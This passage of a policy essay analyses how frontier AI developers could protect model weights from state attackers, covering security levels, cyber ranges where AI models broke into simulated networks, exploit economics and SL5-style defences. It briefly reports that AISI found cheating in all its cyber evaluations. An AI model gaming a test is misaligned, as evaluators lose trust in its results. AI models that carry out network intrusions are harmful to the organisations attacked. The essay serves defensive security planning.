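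The exercise shows that a state could have done at least this much to that agency. A red team can't bribe or threaten employees, or break into suppliers that haven't agreed to take part, and it is unlikely to risk a rare zero-day on a test. It also has to finish within its budget, whereas RAND assumes that an OC5 operation has 1,000 people and several years.

Red-team exercises share a weakness with the record of real break-ins. CISA's team got in by easy routes, so the exercise didn't show whether it could have got in without them. The tests RAND recommends for SL3 partly address this problem. The developer gives an elite outside team substantial funding, its designs and source code, and more access than an outsider would have. The team concentrates on the model weights and also tests what a dishonest employee could do. If such a team fails, the developer has some evidence that it can resist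 attackers of similar skill, but much less evidence that it can resist a state with ten times the staff.

### AI models as test attackers

Testers can now use AI models as attackers and repeat the same attack many times under the same conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, for these tests. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a much harder range without human help.

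AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike earlier ranges, which had a weak path for models to find, Zero Energy had no planted way in. The NCSC reviewed its design. The models started on a machine connected to the network, without a password for the company's Windows systems, and had to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research division.

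| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. This doesn't prove that it would always succeed, since a model with a 78 percent success rate would still succeed in all 12 about 5 percent of the time. But the cost fits badly with RAND's scale, because RAND assumes that money, staff and skill increase together. The scale's $1,000 budget for an OC1 amateur would cover almost six median runs by GPT-6.2 Astra.

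*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do. It is a better guide to what someone could do with stolen weights, because the developer could no longer enforce any safeguards. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects login secrets, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The goal was also narrow, since someone stealing model weights would still have had to find and copy them.

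An error in the router's settings also let the models fake connections from inside the network and skip a stage of the attack, which made the test easier than AISI intended. The error is also a little discouraging, because specialists had spent five months on a small network and still left it in, while a developer's real network is far larger and its staff change it constantly.

The most important omission was probably active defenders. The machines ran automated protection, but no person or AI was there to respond to an attack. If a security team had a 5 percent chance of noticing the intruder in each hour, GPT-6.2 Astra would finish a median run unnoticed about 45 percent of the time, and the slower GPT-6 Astra about 11 percent. A fast attacker therefore needs less stealth, although working fast may also set off more alarms. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put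 offensive cyber within reach of novices* that tests now need active defenders because models have become too capable for simpler tests.

AISI noted that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a person guiding the model could also improve the results. Testers have to check how a model succeeded before they credit it with a skill. In July AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

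Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware, which are closer to the work of a state's exploit developers. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14 and 17 percent in each group. Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to which challenges a model can solve. Neither solved any challenge in the top group, "Elite", so a state's best specialists may still have skills that GPT-6 Astra lacks.

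They may not keep that lead for long. In February AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the length would grow almost sixfold in a year. AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens for this estimate, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million. RAND's scores date from 2024, and RAND warned that the feasibility of some methods might change substantially.

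### Capable models that took easy routes

Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

These incidents come close to directly testing whether a simple break-in can hide a capable attacker, because testers can measure a model's abilities, unlike those of a foreign intelligence agency. If these models were anything like the ones AISI and Irregular tested, an investigator who saw only the reused passwords would have badly underestimated what they could do.

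The incidents support only the claim that capable attackers take easy routes. A model that reuses a password presumably does so because the password works, and nothing suggests that any of these models was saving an exploit for a better target.

### Whether AI shrinks a state's reserve

AI helps software makers find and patch the flaws that a state's stored exploits depend on, but it also makes new exploits easier to produce. There is already good evidence of faster patching. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

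Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. But *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses exploited were new, and that the AI agents' tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. The attackers whom defenders have noticed therefore mostly use AI to exploit familiar weaknesses faster and more cheaply. States may be using it differently, since a state with a model that finds zero-days has good reason to keep them secret.

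Ablon and Bogart estimated that exploits last 6.9 years on average, so a state needs 14 new ones a year to keep a stock of about 100. If AI cuts the average life to one year, the state needs about seven times as many new exploits each year to keep the same stock. That seems within reach for a state with a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of zero-days, though turning a flaw into a reliable exploit takes further work.

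If a software maker and a state use the same model to search a program for flaws, they will tend to find the same ones, and the maker can patch them. The state gains most when it has a better model that finds flaws the maker's model misses, or when users are slow to install the patches.

States can run capable open models without an American company's permission. In July AISI found that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would become available for anyone to download between March and June 2027. But AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps in ability. Open models can also be very cheap to run. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that one long test cost AISI about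 $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AI probably makes a stock of exploits less important to a state, because the state could build new ones as it needed them. That probably doesn't make an AI developer safer. Criminals who could never afford zero-days may now be able to find their own. The scarcest parts of a state's reserve might then be those a model can't produce quickly, such as a recruited employee, tampered hardware or an implant that has been in place for years.

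### Weaknesses in cryptography

Some weaknesses take much longer to repair than a flaw in one program. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and are not publishing their methods.

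The weaknesses lie in the mathematics and have always existed, so a state's own mathematicians could have found them years ago. Nothing in the statement suggests that they did, or explains what an attacker could do with the weaknesses. If one of them allowed a spy to decrypt intercepted messages, they could read a developer's traffic without accessing its computers or leaving anything in its logs. A lack of public reports would then be no evidence against such a capability.

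The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and is meant to resist quantum computers as well. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several more years to move their own systems to it, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems. A weakness like this could stay useful for months or years after people learn of it, whereas a browser zero-day can become useless within days of a patch.

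### What AI developers say about their own security

The two companies also say in the joint statement that they have "tightened security around our most capable models". They don't say what they changed, which attackers they had in mind or whether anyone tested the result. They have a good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker, but outsiders can't give the claim much weight.

Developers make more specific promises in their safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, and found that most efforts to manage these risks were still voluntary. RAND examined the 2024 frameworks and found that they often named the kinds of attackers a developer should keep out, but had no concrete plans for security measures.

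A developer can therefore keep its promises even if they exclude the attackers who matter most here. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report openly put state attackers who use novel chains of zero-days out of scope. This admission is more informative than most security claims, because a company gains little by exaggerating its own weakness. Anthropic also claimed that no other frontier developer could stop such attackers. That is harder to accept on Anthropic's word alone, because it makes Anthropic look no worse than its rivals.

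When developers offer evidence that their defences work, they often say that they know of no theft, which is very weak evidence. Suppose that a well-defended developer has a 1 percent chance of losing its weights each year and a badly defended one has a 10 percent chance, and that each would discover only one theft in five. After three years, the chance of no known theft is 99 percent for the first and 94 percent for the second. Someone who initially saw a 50 percent chance that a developer was well defended should raise it only to 51 percent after three years with no known theft.

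A red-team test could move that estimate much further. Suppose a good team would get into the well-defended developer 30 percent of the time and the badly defended one 90 percent of the time. If the team fails, the chance that the developer is well defended rises from 50 percent to about 88 percent. These numbers are invented, but only a very poor test would provide as little evidence as three quiet years.

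AISI's Control Red Team has tested the internal monitors of leading AI companies, but that is different from trying to steal the weights. The assessments that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 come closer to measuring how well the weights are protected. Anthropic objected that RAND had not seen its internal systems. It could respond by giving an outside team access to those systems and publishing a summary of what the team managed to reach.

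Waiting for such a test is riskier for OpenAI than it was a year ago. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability on its own scale, and Constantin reports that AISI's results support the rating. If the assessments are also right, OpenAI keeps that model behind defences that RAND did not design to stop even a standard state operation.

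## Whether closing the easy routes protects an AI developer

The obvious fixes for a developer at or just below SL3 are to patch every internet-facing server, require MFA on every account, make the help desk verify who is calling and delete old test systems. Hardly anyone argues against these fixes, but people disagree about how much they would help against a state that badly wanted the weights.

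### What each side argues

Most attackers have no stronger methods in reserve, so closing the easy routes should stop nearly everyone at OC1 to OC3. It should also make each state operation more expensive. A state that once only had to guess a password now needs a good exploit, and may lose it by using it, as the people behind Triangulation did when they attacked Kaspersky. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a leader of the SL5 Task Force, which is working out how AI developers could reach SL5, said that developers were probably about three years late but could certainly make attacks much more expensive.

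The size of the weights also helps the defender, and IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* calls them "uniquely defensible" for that reason.

The opposing argument is that a state needs to mount an expensive operation only against the company it cares about most, and that it has been saving its hidden capabilities for that kind of target. IAPS, which recommends better defences, also says that foreign hackers frequently breach high-security government systems. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report that found neither data centres nor AI developers secure enough to stop a state from stealing weights. If the developer itself becomes too hard to enter, the state can target a partner or look for a forgotten copy of the weights.

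### A model of the state's choice

A small model shows when each side is right. Suppose a state gets one attempt at each target and chooses between two methods. An easy attack works with probability c. The reserve works with probability 0.9, but the state loses 0.35 in future value by using it. Axelrod and Iliev's rule compares this loss with the stakes, s, which here run from 0 to 1.

The cheap attack is worth cs to the state, and the reserve is worth 0.9s − 0.35. The state should therefore spend its reserve when

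(0.9 − c)s > 0.35.

If the easy routes are open and c = 0.8, the reserve adds at most 0.1, so the state never uses it. If the targets close most of those routes and c falls to 0.2, the state uses its reserve whenever s is above 0.5. The chance of losing data then falls from 80 percent to 20 percent for a target with stakes of 0.3, but rises from 80 percent to 90 percent for the target with stakes of 1.

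Suppose the stakes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Hardening then cuts the share of targets that the state robs from 80 percent to 55 percent. The average value it steals per target falls only from 0.40 to 0.36, because it still robs the most valuable ones, so hardening does nothing to protect the company it most wants to rob. But half of its attacks now each take 0.35 off its gain, so its net gain falls by more than half, from 0.40 to 0.19.

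Other assumptions give different results:

| Attacker | Chance of theft at stakes of 0.3 | Chance of theft at stakes of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Has no reserve | 80% → 20% | 80% → 20% |
| One attempt, reserve costs 0.35 to use | 80% → 20% | 80% → 90% |
| One attempt, reserve costs 0.75 | 80% → 20% | 80% → 20% |
| One attempt, reserve costs 0.15 | 80% → 90% | 80% → 90% |
| Tries the cheap attack first, then the reserve | 80% → 20% | 98% → 92% |
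| Can try both, but a failed cheap attack alerts the victim | 80% → 20% | 90% → 90% |

*Invented figures. Each cell gives the chance before and after c falls from 0.8 to 0.2. In the last row, the alert cuts the reserve's chance of success to 50 percent.*

Better detection raises the state's expected loss from using the reserve. Once that loss passes 0.7, the state won't use the reserve on anyone. It is hard to raise the loss that far through fear of exposure alone, because a state can't lose more than the tool is worth. The network implant in the earlier example was worth 0.71. Even against a developer certain to expose it, the state would lose only about 0.61 by using it, after allowing for the discount and the chance that the implant would have failed anyway.

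If the state can try both methods in turn, hardening reduces the risk to the top target, but only from 98 percent to 92 percent. It has a larger effect on how often the state has to use its reserve, which rises from 20 percent to 80 percent of its attacks on that target. If a failed easy attack would alert the victim, the state should start with the reserve against a well-defended top target. The developer might then never see the deceptive emails that would have warned it.

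If AI lets a state replace a used-up exploit within days, the state could risk using one on ordinary targets, as in the fourth row. Hardening would then protect far fewer companies from states, although it would still stop attackers without such help.

### Where attackers went when browsers got harder

Google's records of zero-days offer a rough test of whether hardening moves attackers elsewhere. Browsers made up less than 10 percent of the zero-days it detected in 2025, well below their share in 2021 and 2022. Zero-days in operating systems rose from 31 to 39 in a year, and those in business software and devices rose from 36 to a record 43. Just over half of the zero-days that Charrier and colleagues attribute to state espionage groups were in security products and devices at the edge of a network.

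Some attackers seem to have avoided attacking the browser's defences directly. A browser runs web pages in a sandbox, a closed-off area meant to keep malicious code away from the rest of the device. Every sandbox escape that Charrier and colleagues examined from 2025 relied on a component of a particular operating system or piece of hardware, such as the software for a phone's graphics chip, and none would have worked against the browser's sandbox in general.

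Attackers who switch to another route don't always find it harder. They now need longer chains of flaws to break into some phones, which supports the case for hardening. But many flaws in business and network devices came from basic failures, such as not checking what a user had typed. Attackers can often exploit these reliably without the harder task of corrupting a program's memory. So an attacker who gave up on a company's browsers might have found its firewall easier to break into.

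Google suspects that attackers are hiding their exploits better, which could by itself produce a large fall in the number of browser exploits detected. Suppose attackers used 20 browser zero-days in each of two years, and defenders found 75 percent of them in the first year and 40 percent in the second. The count would fall from 15 to 8 even though attackers used just as many. The figures also don't follow individual groups, so they can't show that the same people stopped attacking browsers and started attacking firewalls.

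The account of the Wi-Fi break-in in Washington does follow one group. MFA didn't keep the Russian hackers out, but it forced them to break into neighbouring organisations first, and the target eventually noticed them. Both sides of the argument could reasonably cite this case.

### Defences that work against unknown tools

In the model, when c = 0.2 and the state loses 0.35 by using its reserve, it won't use the reserve if the chance of success is below 55 percent. This suggests that a developer also needs defenses against the state's best tools, but they don't have to work every time. The developer can't patch a flaw it doesn't know about, but it can arrange its systems so that one such flaw, or even several, won't be enough to steal the weights.

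The most detailed public plan for doing this is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft that Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote for the SL5 Task Force. Their acknowledgements list security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Joyce, the former head of the NSA's hacking unit. The draft assumes attackers at OC5 and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips.

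Keeping fewer copies of the weights is the simplest of these defences. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping them only in the data centre where the developer trained the model and perhaps a few others. If each site independently has a 2 percent chance of losing the weights to theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 18 percent with ten sites and 4 percent with two. Commercial pressure pushes companies to make more copies. As *CloakLM* (2026) explains, companies that serve a model to customers spread it over rented chips, shared data centres and distant locations. Thiergart said in 2025 that weights were sometimes stored on researchers' laptops.

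Under the SL5 standard, the developer also isolates the weights. It trains and uses its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, any machine that can read the weights belongs to a "weight enclave", which occupies a single facility and has no direct network link to any other enclave. Only code that has passed testing and has a valid digital signature may run there. Researchers can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, and experiments written by AI models run outside it. An intruder with a researcher's password could therefore query a model but not copy its weights.

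### How slowly weights can leave

The standard's most distinctive measure is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. The limit is in the hardware, so it should hold even if the intruder controls all the software and nobody notices the theft.

Suppose the weights fill two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. If the enclave can send out one million bits a second, copying them would take about 185 days even if the thief used the whole connection. If the thief could shrink the files to a quarter of their size by storing each weight less precisely, copying them would still take 46 days. The same connection could carry roughly 30,000 tokens of text a second, which might be enough for a research team.

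It wouldn't be enough for a popular product. A million people who each receive 50 tokens a second need about 1.6 billion bits a second. At that speed a thief could send out the full two terabytes in under three hours, or in less than 12 days by hiding in 1 percent of the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the answers it has to send out. They have not yet settled on a limit, but they suggest ways to reduce the traffic, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answer.

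The standard therefore best suits a developer that keeps its strongest model for its own research, and the standard's main use case is a company close to automating AI research. But the rate limit would do little to protect that company's research know-how, because a page of notes would pass through the million-bit connection in a fortieth of a second.

### Layers that fail separately

For links between sites, the standard requires two encryption devices in a row, made by different manufacturers. If a state has an independent 5 percent chance of being able to defeat each one, it has a 0.25 percent chance of being able to defeat both. If there is also a 1 percent chance of a weakness that affects both, the total rises to about 1.2 percent, most of it from the shared weakness.

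The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December show how two suppliers' products could share a weakness. Two manufacturers write different software and design different circuits, but they may use the same mathematics. Thiergart and colleagues chose two suppliers to guard against mistakes in one company's product. They list the security of long-distance links, even those with several encryption devices, as an open question.

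Two other layers may currently be weak. The standard calls for AI chips that keep weights secret even from the computers they are attached to, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on the attached computer's processor for this protection, and commercial chip makers don't claim that their chips resist physical attacks. The standard also requires two approved people to be present wherever protected information is stored. A private company may be unable to vet those people well enough without a government's help, a question Thiergart and colleagues also leave unanswered.

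### A data centre built for one job

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a more restricted design for facilities that run finished models but don't train new ones. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. For the most important components, it uses formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs that a design meets its specification.

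A data diode that only lets data in can't carry stolen weights out, whatever exploit the intruder has. But a model is useless if its answers can't leave, so designers also have to provide an outgoing path that is narrow and simple enough to check.

The restrictions are severe. The software is fixed, connections are limited and few people may enter. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides co-written by a RAND researcher, describes a similar facility that tolerates delays, runs intermittently and has no networking. Comer and Young removed every step and feature they could do without, and concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system "has limited upside". If they are right, a developer can't reach this level of protection by gradually improving its existing data centres.

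RAND says such centres can be built now with proven technologies, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A government could use one to analyse intelligence reports, but a company couldn't run a consumer chatbot from it. The design therefore protects a copy of a model inside the facility, but any copy the developer keeps elsewhere for paying customers is as exposed as before.

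### Rules for partners

Weak partners can undo much of the benefit of hardening. In the toy model, suppose the developer lowers c to 0.2, but a cloud host with a copy of the weights still has a c of 0.6. A state with stakes of 1 should attack the host, because it would gain 0.6 by doing so without its reserve and only 0.55 by using its reserve. Criminals and states with lower stakes would also attack the host. If the host then lowers its own c to 0.2, everyone without a reserve is much less likely to succeed, but the state with the highest stakes goes back to using its reserve. Partners that hold weights therefore need the isolation and outgoing limits as well as better passwords.

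The SL5 standard requires developers to put security requirements in their contracts and to make contractors pass those requirements on to their own suppliers. It also includes checks on fourth- and fifth-party suppliers, which would cover companies like the one that hosted Fireworks's research machines. Developers must keep a list of suppliers, rank them by how critical they are and assess them continuously.

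A contract needs a standard to refer to, and the standards for AI data centres are still unfinished. IAPS found that none existed specifically for them. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that centres for training frontier models are a distinct class of infrastructure, because they concentrate so much value and face threats from both states and insiders. In July the US standards agency NIST published a draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which looks for gaps in the security of AI data centres. NIST's agenda for a workshop that month (2026) lists talks on the SL5 standard and on a RAND standard for SL3.

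Confidential computing, which Irregular and Anthropic have described, can also reduce how much a developer has to trust its host. The model runs in a part of the hardware that the host's operating system and administrators can't read, and the hardware produces cryptographic evidence of which code is running. This would help against a bribed administrator, but perhaps less against a state that could tamper with the chip itself.

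A small data supplier or testing firm seems very unlikely to withstand an OC5 operation, whatever security its contract requires. It seems more realistic to limit what such partners hold. A tester can question a model through a closely watched account, and a data supplier doesn't need to know which model its work will train.

### What it would cost and who would pay

The SL5 standard doesn't include a cost estimate. The clearest one comes from Nevo, who also worked on RAND's report about model weights. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, he says he thinks full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, and proposes that the US government own them and run them with private partners, much as it does its national laboratories. He would begin with small pilot facilities that run models but don't do the main training.

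Nevo gives two reasons why developers won't spend enough on security by themselves. They bear only part of the harm from a theft, and a company that spends heavily may fall behind rivals that don't. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $10 billion and everyone else $50 billion, and a $15 billion facility would lower the chance of theft from 80 percent to 30 percent. The developer would avoid an expected loss of only $5 billion, less than the price of the facility, so it wouldn't build it. The country as a whole would avoid an expected loss of $30 billion, so it would make sense for the government to pay most of the bill.

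*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) suggests direct funding, tax incentives and government contracts that depend on reaching a given level of security. It also suggests minimum requirements for all developers, so that none loses out by spending more on security. Thiergart proposed cheaper electricity and exemptions from building regulations as rewards. *AI Security Priorities* discloses that several of the people who wrote it work for Irregular, which sells security testing and would profit from some of the paper's recommendations.

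*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that very strict security would severely affect recruitment, retention and the speed of research. These effects may matter more than the financial cost. Thiergart said that the extreme compartmentalisation of secret government programmes would make AI developers prohibitively unproductive, and that their engineers don't want to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. The SL5 standard addresses the problem of location by allowing offices in cities such as San Francisco to connect to the isolated network if they meet the same requirements, but each such office gives spies another possible way in.

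Gekker and colleagues estimate that developers could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, but that SL5 would take at least five years and government help. The SL5 Task Force hopes to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, and 19 months later the reported assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Different people made these judgements in different ways, but they don't suggest rapid progress, which is a reason for caution about both timetables.

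The Task Force wants developers to prepare the buildings, chips and staff so that they can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. This would postpone much of the disruption until a model was valuable enough to justify it. But under Axelrod and Iliev's rule, a state should use a capability quickly if it expects it to stop working soon. A state that learned a developer had decided to switch would have little reason to save any access it already had, and up to six months to use it.
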